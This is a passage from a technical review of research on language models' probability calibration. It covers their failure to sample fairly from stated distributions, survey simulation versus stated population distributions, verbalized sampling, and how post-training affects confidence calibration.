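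Post-training seems to be responsible for much of this. On the marble problems, it cut the models' entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, to about 47% of the correct level. The comparison with base models is rough, however, because they put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours. A second set of problems, which ask for a number drawn evenly from a short interval, allows a cleaner comparison. On these, the most likely digit received 28% of the probability in base models and 66% after post-training, compared with a correct figure of 23%. It was the same digit before and after post-training in about half the cases.

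When models gave extreme probabilities, they often favoured the less common colour. With 51 purple and 98 white marbles, GPT-4o-mini gave purple a probability of 99.8%, apparently because purple was listed first. When the prompt listed white first, it favoured the more common colour in 99 of 100 problems. Llama-3.1-8B tended to pick whichever colour was listed second.

Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025) reports a rerun on newer models, with 10,000 new problems per model. GPT-5.2 collapsed onto the mode, always favouring the colour with the higher number. GPT-4.1-mini almost always favoured the first colour in the prompt, whatever the numbers. GPT-5.1 behaved quite differently from GPT-5.2, and GPT-4o still had the lowest average error. The two GPT-5 models return token probabilities only with reasoning effort set to "none", so the rerun does not measure how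 they behave after reasoning.

### Predicting a marble or drawing one

GPT-5.2 always favoured the more common colour, as Wagner and Abend would expect of a good predictor. That doesn't explain GPT-4.1-mini's answers, because always naming the first colour is neither a good prediction nor a fair draw.

Lovering and colleagues asked for token probabilities that match the numbers in the text, but then gave the models an unfinished sentence about a marble that somebody had already picked. A model could treat this as a request for the right word. They also never asked the models to write down the chance of red, so their results can't distinguish a model that would state the wrong odds from one that would state the right odds but fail to match them in its token probabilities.

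Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, filled both gaps. They gave GPT-4o an explicit target distribution and asked for a single draw in each of 200 requests at temperature 1.

| Requested distribution | What GPT-4o returned |
|---|---|
| A 70%, B 30% | A every time |
| A 30%, B 70% | B every time |
| 50%, 30%, 20% over three options | the likeliest option 98% of the time |
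| 1 or 5 equally often, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 every time |
| 1 to 5 equally often | one number 94% of the time |

In the first two rows, swapping the percentages swapped the answer, so the model used the instruction. It also avoided 2, 3 and 4 as instructed, but didn't produce the even split requested in the same sentence. Asking for a 70/30 split made the token probabilities more lopsided. The odds in favour of A were about 700 to 1 without the instruction and about 2.5 million to 1 with it. Bringing the second figure down to 70/30 would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's limit is 2.

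The researchers then asked the same model to describe the distribution in a single answer, for five targets that included the 70/30 split. On average, 3% of the probability was on the wrong outcomes when the model wrote out the probabilities, compared with 52% when it drew one outcome at a time. Most of that 3% was noise from the 200 computer-generated draws used for scoring.

This answers the objection for GPT-4o. The model received a plain request for random draws, could state the right probabilities, and still gave the mode. The result is weaker evidence about forecasting, because the prompt contained the percentages and the model only had to copy them.

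In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-70B a test it could not pass by copying. They showed it sets of 100 coin flips generated in Python and asked whether each set came from a coin with a given bias. The model was good at rejecting the wrong biases. When it generated the flips itself, one per request, the same test matched them to the intended coin much less often because they included too many 1s.

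Jang and colleagues also looked for the point in training where draws go wrong. The share of misplaced probability rose from 19% to 34% between the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, from 20% to 45% for Mistral-7B, and from 20% to 54% for Qwen2.5-7B. The Mistral model had no RLHF, according to its developers' public description, so RLHF can't be the only cause. In OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage, the share was 24% for the base model, 32% after supervised fine-tuning, 41% after DPO, and 44% after reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

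The base models saw three worked examples in their prompts and the post-trained models saw none, which could explain part of the gap. But when the researchers kept the prompt fixed and gradually added the changes that post-training had made to Qwen2.5's weights, the error still climbed from 20% to 46%. Post-trained Llama was an exception in coming within 2 percentage points of a 70/30 split, but it missed a fair coin by 41 points, so the first result may have been luck.

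### Which distributions fail

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) ran the broadest test of random draws in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*. They asked 11 models for numbers from 15 standard distributions, either with 1,000 separate requests for one number or with one request for 1,000 numbers. The results below show how many distributions each model passed a statistical test on, and its error on the simplest target, a 70/30 coin. A model that always gave the likelier side would have an error of 0.30 against an exact 70/30 split, but about 0.32 here because the researchers compared the answers with a random reference sample.

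| Model | Passed, separate requests | Passed, one long answer | 70/30 error, separate | 70/30 error, long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
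| Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The test is strict enough that 1,000 draws from a 70/30 coin fail if the split is more than about 4 points from 70%, so Gemini's long answers failed with a split that many users would find good enough. The errors from separate requests are more serious. Five models scored 0.32 and GPT-4o scored 0.31, which is what a model would score if it almost always chose the likelier side.

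In long answers, the models passed 11 of 33 tests on the three simplest targets (an even spread over an interval, a bell curve and the 70/30 coin). On four somewhat harder ones, such as counts of random events, they passed 1 of 44. On the eight most complex they passed 6 of 88, and GPT-4o had three of those passes.

When every outcome is equally likely, there is no mode, but models' answers still cluster. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it chose 42 in 78% of requests. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of requests. Models from five other families favoured 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

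Even when a distribution has a mode, a model can favour another value. Google DeepMind's *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated draws from a bell curve with Qwen3-14B. The answers clustered about half a standard deviation to either side of the mean, rather than at the mean, the most likely value. In another test, a model had to choose evenly among left, right, up, down and fire, and it favoured "up". When the order was changed to up, down, left, right, fire, it favoured "left" and "right", so the third item in the list was among the favourites both times.

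Position also affects models' choices in practical tasks. Zhao and colleagues had models write 1,000 medical exam questions, one per request, and told them to spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and 4.5% at A, while GPT-4o put 46.8% at B and 5.5% at D. Gu and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro to guard four servers by picking one to inspect, each with equal probability. It chose server C 70% of the time and server D 0.1% of the time. An attacker who noticed this could attack D and succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if every server were equally likely to be inspected.

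### Many draws in one answer

Models get the proportions closer to right when they list many draws in one answer, because each draw can depend on the earlier ones. After a run of heads, the model can add some tails. But this means the draws are no longer independent. In a test by Gu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a long list of digits in nearly even proportions, but the list repeated every ten values, so every digit after the tenth was predictable. The first value in each list was also biased, which suggests that the model still can't draw a single number fairly.

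They tried a compromise in which each request included all the earlier draws. When the target distribution was uniform, the proportions were roughly right, though the model tended not to repeat recent values. When the request included only the last draw, Gemini mostly alternated between low digits and 7. Neither kind of history produced a good bell curve, nor did long answers.

Zhao and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 on lists of up to 2,000 numbers, and found that the distance from the target distribution grew once the lists passed about 1,000 numbers.

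People are also poor at choosing randomly. Lovering and colleagues had volunteers and models play 100-round games in which they tried to choose heads or tails unpredictably, while a simple program tried to guess each choice from the earlier ones. A truly random player would win 50% of rounds. The volunteers and GPT-4-turbo each won 33%, GPT-4o won 36% and GPT-3.5 won 40%. Models may therefore have learned this weakness from human text, although the base models' relatively even token probabilities show that this isn't the whole explanation. Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, for an even draw from the digits 0 to 9. The base version gave each digit a probability between 5% and 14%, while the post-trained version put 97% on two digits.

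### What reasoning and code can repair

Written reasoning improves the draws only slightly. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o pick a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if it was below 0.7 and B otherwise. This standard method is correct, but the numbers the model picked averaged 0.46 and never exceeded 0.65, so it answered A every time. Across their five target distributions, written reasoning reduced the misplaced probability only from 52% to 48%.

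Xiao and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning from zero to about 500 words. Longer reasoning helped Llama-3.1-70B slightly, but GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen-2.5 showed no consistent gain. The wording of the coin's description mattered more. For Llama, the average error over 101 different biases was 25 percentage points when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and 12 points when it gave both probabilities. Always choosing the likelier side would also give an average error of 25 points, while a perfect sampler's would be about 3. Other models did best with other wordings.

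A language model can sample correctly by writing and running code, as long as each run uses a different seed, the starting value from which a program computes its "random" numbers. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python, the programs were sensible but the answers kept repeating, probably because the environment started every run from the same seed. The researchers then told the models to set the seed from the current time. Gemini 3 Pro did so reliably and sampled correctly, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out that line of code.

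A user can also put a random number in the prompt and ask the model to convert it. To choose among seven colours, for example, the model divides the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and finds the part that contains the number. With this method, Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters passed the test for choosing evenly among options, and those with 8 billion or more also passed the test for the bell curve. The calculation is deterministic, so the model doesn't have to produce any randomness itself. This supports the view that models understand probability but have trouble producing randomness.

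The fix by Xiao and colleagues supplies only part of the randomness from outside the model. A computer flips a fair coin, and the model accepts or rejects the result. To get 70% 1s, it should accept every 1 and accept a 0 with probability 3/7, about 43%. Half of all flips are then accepted 1s and about 21% are accepted 0s, so 70% of the accepted results are 1s. The model must still choose randomly whether to accept each 0, but the coin limits the effect of its bias. Llama's average error over four wordings fell from about 20 percentage points to 6.

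Some methods ask the model to write its own random string and use that as the seed. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) collected 1,000 strings of 16 characters from each model. Every model overused some characters, such as #, @ and digits, and almost never used others. These strings can't be treated as fair seeds, but they can still be useful if they vary enough between requests and the method mixes their characters well.

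### Training for controlled randomness

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tried to correct the draws themselves. They fine-tuned 12 open models (0.6 to 27 billion parameters) on requests for a random number from a named distribution, then tested them on distributions not used in training.

One version of the training gave the model the correct probability for every next token. For example, if the answer so far is "4.", the correct probability for "2" is the chance that a number beginning with "4." continues as "4.2". The other version was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on many random draws from the target distribution. Both versions cut the error by a median factor of two to four, with little difference between them.

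The training carried over to requests that don't name a distribution, such as "name a random city". With the first version of the training, the share of distinct answers in 100 requests rose from 11% to 49% for Qwen3-14B and from 6% to 40% for Gemma-3-27B. That share fell for both Llama models and the smallest Qwen. The balance of correct answers in exam questions improved for most models, but several produced more questions in an unusable format.

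Scores on grade-school arithmetic dropped substantially, perhaps because the training consisted of short answers without reasoning. Most of the models also did worse on a combined test of general abilities, although a few of the larger ones improved. Baldelli and colleagues still recommend an ordinary random number generator for any distribution that someone can write down. They see a use for the training when nobody can list the possible answers in advance.

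## Survey answers: stating a population's distribution or imitating its members

When a prompt contains the right percentages, a model only has to copy them. For a survey, it has to estimate how people would answer, and researchers can compare the result with real responses. Some researchers already use models in place of respondents. In silicon sampling, they describe a person in the prompt, have the model answer as that person, repeat this for many people and count the answers, which gives a sampled distribution. They can also get a stated distribution by asking the model directly what share of the population would choose each answer.

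### One survey, three ways to ask

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked five models the same survey questions in three ways. Each prompt named a group, such as Democrats, and in half of the conditions it also gave the group's true answers to five similar questions. The model was asked to state the share of the group that would choose each option, to write a list of 30 answers from imagined members of the group, or to give one answer, for which the researchers read the token probabilities. The questions came from American and international opinion surveys and from a new survey about which books people would like to read.

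The table shows the share of each method's probability that would have to move to a different answer to match the human distribution.

| Model or simple rule | Stated distribution | List of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus | 23% | 33% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 23% | 28% | 55% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 33% | 50% |
| Anthropic's Haiku | 25% | 31% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 32% | 46% |
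| *Rule: the same share for every answer* | 36% | | |
| *Rule: 100% on the group's most common answer* | 71% | | |

A model that reported only each group's true mode would misplace 71% of the probability. The stated distributions were far more accurate than that, and more accurate than an even split. The token probabilities were less accurate than an even split because they were concentrated on one or two answers. Some of the gap between stated distributions and lists is sampling noise, since even 30 random draws from the true distribution would misplace about 12%. This noise doesn't affect token probabilities.

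Flattening the token probabilities with a higher temperature cut GPT-4's error from 55% to 27%, but Llama's only from 50% to 47%.

An error of 23% is still large. On the American survey and the book survey, GPT-4's stated distributions had an error of 20%, compared with 25% for crowd workers guessing how a group had answered. Meister and colleagues point out that nobody would base social science on guesses like the crowd workers'. The models also relied on stereotypes. When told only to answer as Democrats, they gave the answer "very unlikely" to read a given book an average probability of 13%, while 33% of real Democrats chose it. The models misjudged which answers were common, so widening their distributions wouldn't necessarily correct the error. Showing them real answers to similar questions did reduce it.

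Jang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with GPT-4o on 100 questions from the American pollster Pew Research Center. They described 100 imaginary people by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and had the model answer every question once as each person. The combined answers misplaced 46% of the probability, against 22% when the model stated the population's distribution in one reply. Stating the distribution was still more accurate when they matched the imaginary people to those who had answered each question.

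When some prompts were repeated 50 times, the model gave the same answer every time for the same imaginary person in 57% of cases. Real people who share six characteristics still disagree, and silicon sampling loses that disagreement. Suppose 70% of one group and 60% of another, equally large group support a policy. If the model gives every person the likelier answer for their group, simulated support is 100%, though the true figure is 65%.

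Jang and colleagues suggest that researchers who need a separate answer from each simulated person shuffle the answer options and reword the question between calls. This cut the error by 21%, to about 36%, because it made the answers vary more. The error was still well above that of the stated distribution.

### BehaviorBench

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to newer models and other kinds of behaviour. Nine of its 12 tasks have a human distribution to match. Three of these nine use economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with another player. Three ask for an answer to one of the 50 items in a personality questionnaire, and three ask for a personality score or an age.

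They tested 14 general-purpose models and six that developers had further trained on behavioural data. Of these six, Centaur was trained on psychology experiments, the Socrates models on social-science surveys, and OSim on conversations, role-play and social simulations.

The researchers got the sampled distribution by asking the model for one move or answer at a time and pooling the results. In most tasks, each prompt described a real participant. For the stated distribution, the researchers asked the model once for the whole population's probabilities. The table gives each distribution's Wasserstein distance from the human distribution (lower is better), with sampled first and stated second. The games use a scale of 0 to 100, while the questionnaire has five possible answers.

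| Model | First move in a game | Questionnaire answer, given demographics | Questionnaire answer, given the person's 49 other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 / 8.9 | 0.73 / 0.36 | 0.34 / 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 / 5.4 | 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.36 / 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 / 6.5 | 0.88 / 0.39 | 0.40 / 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.2 / 10.5 | 1.02 / 0.51 | 0.47 / 0.59 |
| OSim-8B | 21.9 / 11.9 | 0.90 / 0.53 | 0.60 / 0.62 |
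| Centaur-70B | 16.9 / 32.3 | 0.43 / 0.78 | 0.49 / 0.87 |
| *Resampled human answers* | 2.0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The last row shows how far a random resample of the human answers is from the original set, so even a perfect model would not normally reach zero.

Huang and colleagues report both kinds of distribution for 13 of the general-purpose models. Across the nine tasks, the stated distribution was closer to the human one in 85 of 117 comparisons, including every comparison on first moves in games and on questionnaire answers predicted from demographics.

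Most of the exceptions came from two tasks. In one, the prompt included a person's 49 other answers, and 12 of the 13 models did better when sampled. With that much detail about each person, the pooled predictions could pick up real differences between people. In the other, models guessed ages from personality scores, and 11 of the 13 did better when sampled. The participants' median age was 22, so a cluster of young guesses may have scored well even if it was too narrow.

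Huang and colleagues conclude that models trained on behavioural data tend to do better when sampled than when asked to state a distribution. This conclusion depends heavily on Centaur, which did better when sampled on all nine tasks. The other three models trained on such data did better when stating the distribution in 14 of 27 cases. Centaur's stated distributions for the games were by far the worst of any model's. It also answered only 38% of economics contest questions correctly, compared with 66% for Llama-3.3-70B, so its training may have weakened its general ability to answer questions.

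### Why good guesses make a narrow population

The sampled answers from general-purpose models were too similar to one another. Among models in the top five on either of the benchmark's two leaderboards, the general-purpose ones reproduced only 53% to 70% of the human standard deviation, compared with 93% for Centaur.

This isn't necessarily a mistake, because most of the prompts asked for a prediction about one person. As with the coin tosses earlier, always naming the most likely answer is right more often than guessing in proportion to the true shares. A model that predicts each person as well as possible will therefore produce a simulated population that is too uniform.

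Models show the same trade-off between accuracy and matching the human distribution when they predict questionnaire answers from demographics. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy, 32.4%, but its distance from the human distribution was 0.88. Centaur had the smallest distance, 0.43, but its accuracy was only 24.7%.

A model that learned more about people could improve on both measures. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B on about 649,000 examples of human behaviour and related research, using none of the test data. The models improved by 46% to 63% on whole distributions and by 4% to 12% on predictions about individuals. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the mix of answers in its examples, which helps explain why the models improved more on distributions.

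### What post-training removes

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) found signs of this problem earlier, in *Evaluating Language Models as Risk Scores*. Their software package, folktexts, turns US census records into questions, such as whether a person with a certain age, education and occupation earns more than $50,000 a year. Since people with identical records can have different incomes, the right answer is a probability. The researchers took token probabilities from multiple-choice answers and found that base models overstated uncertainty, while instruction-tuned models understated it. Asking the instruction-tuned models to state a probability improved their calibration substantially.

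Later work supports the finding about instruction-tuned models. Meister and colleagues found that these models' token probabilities were too concentrated in their surveys, and Jang and colleagues found that models' draws became less accurate after post-training. But the base models' draws were also unreliable, so post-training seems to worsen an existing problem.

If post-training only made one answer more common by default, a model could still give the others when asked for a different viewpoint or for the whole distribution. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether models keep this ability. They distinguish default collapse, in which a model's ordinary answers settle on one perspective, from a loss of in-context steerability, in which the model can no longer adopt another perspective when prompted.

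The researchers used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of three models to favour one side and tested them on other questions throughout training. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all neutral questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. They also became steadily worse at giving the other side's answer on request. DPO and RLHF had similar effects, and the models lost more of this ability when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker.

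In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. In only a small share could it identify the answer but refuse to give it. Further training on identification alone restored much of the lost steerability and left the default preference mostly unchanged. The initial training was deliberately one-sided, unlike that of commercial models, and the researchers did not ask for population percentages. Still, the results show that post-training can damage a model's ability to identify alternative views as well as make it less likely to mention them.

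Training can also work in the other direction. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, give a model many attempts at the same prompt and reward each answer by

2 × (target share of the answer − its share among the other attempts)

If 30% of people should choose A but 50% of the model's other attempts were A, another A gets a reward of −0.4. Over many attempts, this pushes the sampled distribution toward the target. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on marble draws and international survey questions whose prompts gave the correct percentages. On new prompts of the same kinds, training removed 80% to 92% of the error beyond what random sampling would cause. On the book survey, which was not in the training data, it removed 61% to 72%.

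The error still fell by 56% to 69% when the new prompts omitted the percentages and the model had to infer them from a respondent's country or the contents of an urn. The training lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by 2.1 points.

### Verbalized sampling

Asking for percentages is easy when a survey offers five possible answers, but for open-ended questions, someone first has to work out what the possible answers are. Raising the temperature doesn't solve this. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 14 models ranked many valid next tokens among invalid ones, so a higher temperature makes both more likely.

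The verbalized sampling method of Zhang and colleagues instead changes the prompt to ask the model for several possible responses, typically five, each with a probability. A program can then draw one response using those probabilities as weights. If a model playing a potential donor lists $0 at 50%, $1 at 30% and $2 at 20%, the program picks $1 in 30% of draws. The random choice happens outside the model, which avoids the faulty draws described in the previous section. To get many responses, the user repeats the request and combines the lists.

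According to the theory of typicality bias, a post-trained model tends to give the base model's most typical answer when asked for a single answer. When asked for a list without probabilities, it tends to give typical answers equal weight. Asking for probabilities can recover the base model's unequal weights.

In three of their tests, Zhang and colleagues had a distribution to compare with:

- **US states:** They averaged the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet attached to the 50 states over ten trials and compared them with how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text. The match was close, with a KL divergence of 0.12. When models had to name one state at a time, they kept giving a few, such as California and Texas.

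- **Donations:** Models played people whom a persuader was asking to donate to a charity, and the researchers compared the amounts with those from 200 real conversations. Verbalized sampling gave more realistic amounts than ordinary prompting. With GPT-4.1 it matched a smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on real conversations.

- **Questions with many answers:** On 40 questions such as "Name a US state", verbalized sampling came closer to the frequencies in web text and produced more of the valid answers. The researchers counted how often each answer appeared in the lists and ignored the probabilities attached to it.

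Only the donation test used a distribution of human behaviour. Web text shows how often writers mention a state, not how often people would choose it or how likely an event is to happen there.

Some of the added variety comes from asking for several answers at once. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared prompts that asked for one answer, two answers, or as many valid answers as possible, and the last of these gave the most diverse set. Zhang and colleagues had people rate pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes scored 1.83 when requested one at a time, 2.93 in plain lists and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. Stories scored 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06, so asking for probabilities made more difference for stories than for jokes. Neither comparison tests whether the probabilities are accurate.

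For surveys with fixed options, verbalized sampling amounts to asking for the population's distribution. Jang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two methods on their 100 Pew questions. For open-ended questions, a list of five answers assigns zero probability to any answer the model omits, even if the five probabilities add up to 100%.

### Are the attached probabilities right?

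The accuracy of the distributions that models state depends a good deal on the model. GPT-4o accurately described simple distributions that the prompt gave it. The small Qwen model in the study by Arabi and colleagues correctly named the type of distribution and its parameters in at least 90% of cases for five common types. But when it listed outcomes with their probabilities, the median list put 71% of the probability in the wrong place. Samples drawn from such a list reproduce its errors.

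Larger models seem to have improved more at stating distributions than at producing them one answer at a time. In the BehaviorBench task of predicting personality scores from demographics, Qwen3-4B had a distance (lower is better) of 9.73 when it stated the distribution and 5.14 when sampled. Claude Opus 5 had distances of 1.25 and 4.96, so the two models scored nearly the same when sampled.

On questionnaire answers, Opus 5's stated distributions had a distance of 0.36 from the human distributions, not far above the 0.26 expected from random variation in the human data. The human distributions were rough because the 1,000 test responses were spread over 50 items, leaving only about 20 answers per item.

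A stated distribution can receive the same distance score whether it is too narrow, too flat or centred on the wrong answer. In these studies, stated distributions are usually closer to human answers than sampled ones, but the scores don't show whether the remaining error comes from overconfidence or hedging.

### A divided population is not an uncertain event

A model can describe how people differ without being good at forecasting. Suppose 60% of voters support a ballot measure that needs a simple majority. A model that imitates voters accurately will say "yes" 60% of the time, but the measure's chance of passing depends on how uncertain the 60% estimate is, which can't be determined from the split among voters alone. If the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the chance of a majority is about 98%. If the standard deviation is 10 points, it is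 about 84%.

A model can also match a population's distribution while predicting its individual members poorly. If it draws each person's answer from the national distribution, the combined answers will look right even though none of them depends on who the person is. On BehaviorBench, Centaur ranked second of 20 models at matching distributions but 18th at predicting individuals.

Survey questions may also be easier for models than forecasts because pollsters have often published results for the same or similar questions before the model was trained. A model may therefore state a good distribution partly by recalling those results. Future events have no published percentages to recall, so the model has to estimate how much its evidence supports each outcome.

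## Questions with one right answer: stated confidence and lists of alternatives

Many questions have one right answer, which a model may not know. Asked for the third US president, a model might write "Thomas Jefferson" and add that it is 90% sure. The answer is settled, so the 90% describes the model's knowledge. Researchers need only an answer key to check whether such figures are calibrated.

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers with similar confidence, take the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that is 90% confident in every answer but right 70% of the time has an error of 0.20. If the same model gave 70% confidence to every answer, its error would be zero even though its confidence wouldn't distinguish right answers from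 wrong ones, so researchers often report the Brier score as well.

### Which stage of training harms calibration

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the largest model's token probabilities for the options closely matched how often those options were correct, as long as the prompt listed them. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration.

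After RLHF, the same models looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. That temperature turns a 99/1 split into about 86/14, and a 95/5 split into about 76/24. It keeps the options in the same order, so RLHF seems to have exaggerated the models' preferences without reordering them. The formula for typicality bias predicts this kind of even sharpening. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

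OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows a similar loss. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it. Developers now rarely publish such figures. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the evidence on which stage of training worsens calibration therefore comes from small open models.

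Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, blamed instruction tuning, the supervised fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions, for poor calibration. They tuned LLaMA-7B on two datasets, and calibration usually got worse with each pass through the data. Alpaca, which an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks, harmed calibration more than the other dataset, a set of conversations written by volunteers. The researchers suspect this is because Alpaca's examples are too alike. Karouzos and colleagues gave the same explanation for the loss of variety in Olmo 3. Adding RLHF afterwards did not make calibration worse.

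That last result is only weak evidence that RLHF is harmless. The researchers used LoRA for RLHF, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of new ones. In their tests of instruction tuning, LoRA did much less damage than ordinary training. They also applied RLHF to the Alpaca model, whose calibration had already worsened.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports a different pattern in three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but a version that also had DPO was significantly miscalibrated. The paper's explanation is that only the first two learned from a proper scoring rule. Both findings can be right, because a model that learns to match unusually uniform examples will be overconfident elsewhere.

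*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated the comparison on MMLU with six newer models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. It also tested whether the chat format, which labels each message as the user's or the assistant's, was responsible. The table averages the results over the six models.

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
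|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68% | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 72% | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 73% | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Most of the loss of calibration was present even without the chat format. In that format, the smaller Gemma model was right 58% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.42, which is what we would expect if it were nearly certain of every answer. The comparison doesn't settle the dispute over which training stage is responsible, because companies usually put instruction-tuned models through preference training too.

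### Asking for confidence in words

These results mostly concern token probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested whether models trained with human feedback are better calibrated when they state their confidence. They asked each question ten times and used the share of samples that agreed with the most common answer as a measure of confidence. In other prompts, they asked the model for one, two or four guesses, each with a probability, and kept the guess with the highest stated probability. The table gives the calibration error on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

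| Model | Sampled answers | One guess | Two guesses | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.207 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.134 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.153 | 0.105 |

Only three of the five models were better calibrated than their sampled answers when they stated their confidence in a single guess, but all five were when they gave four guesses. Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology, where people become less overconfident after they consider other answers. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier shown a model five of its own sampled answers before asking whether one of them was true. This considerably improved its judgment of short answers but helped less with long ones.

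Results on the other two sets of questions were mixed. On trivia, every model was better calibrated with one stated guess than with sampling, and extra guesses did not consistently improve calibration. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the errors with four guesses were still between 0.20 and 0.37. Listing alternatives doesn't help much if the model gives a wrong answer high confidence. Having GPT-3.5 write out its reasoning first made little difference.

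Listing four guesses also did little to show which answers were wrong. Tian and colleagues rescaled each method's confidences with a fitted temperature, which removes most of the general overconfidence, and then computed Brier scores, where lower is better. On the science questions, GPT-4 scored 0.165 with one guess and 0.185 with four. Listing four guesses had lowered its average confidence to about the right level, but a simple rescaling could do much the same.

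Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got far worse results from stated percentages because they asked about one answer at a time. They presented each of the four options in an MMLU question as the model's answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. Since one of the four is correct, a calibrated model's percentages would average 25%. In the chat format, the instruction-tuned models had an average calibration error of 0.61. A model that stated 86% for every option, right or wrong, would have the same error.

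The difference between the two studies suggests why lists help. A model that assigns probabilities to A, B, C and D together has to lower one to raise another, but a model that rates each option separately can give all four 86%.

### Confidence in one's own answer

In the test with one option at a time, the option appeared as the assistant's message, as if the model had written it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then moved the same option into the user's message and asked again. They measured confidence in three ways: the token probability of "true", a stated percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers.

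| Measure | Extra confidence when the answer is the model's own | Extra calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "true" | 16 points | 0.10 |
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Phrase | 27 points | 0.26 |

The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 35 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen. Kadavath and colleagues had noted that their models couldn't reliably distinguish their own text from somebody else's. The chat format labels who wrote each message, and those labels alone were enough to raise confidence.

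The paper recommends pasting the model's answer into a user message before asking for a confidence, as an easy fix. This should reduce overconfidence, but the test probably makes it look more effective than it is. Three of the four options are wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence will improve calibration. If a model is already right 90% of the time, the fix could make it underconfident.

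### The preference for confident answers

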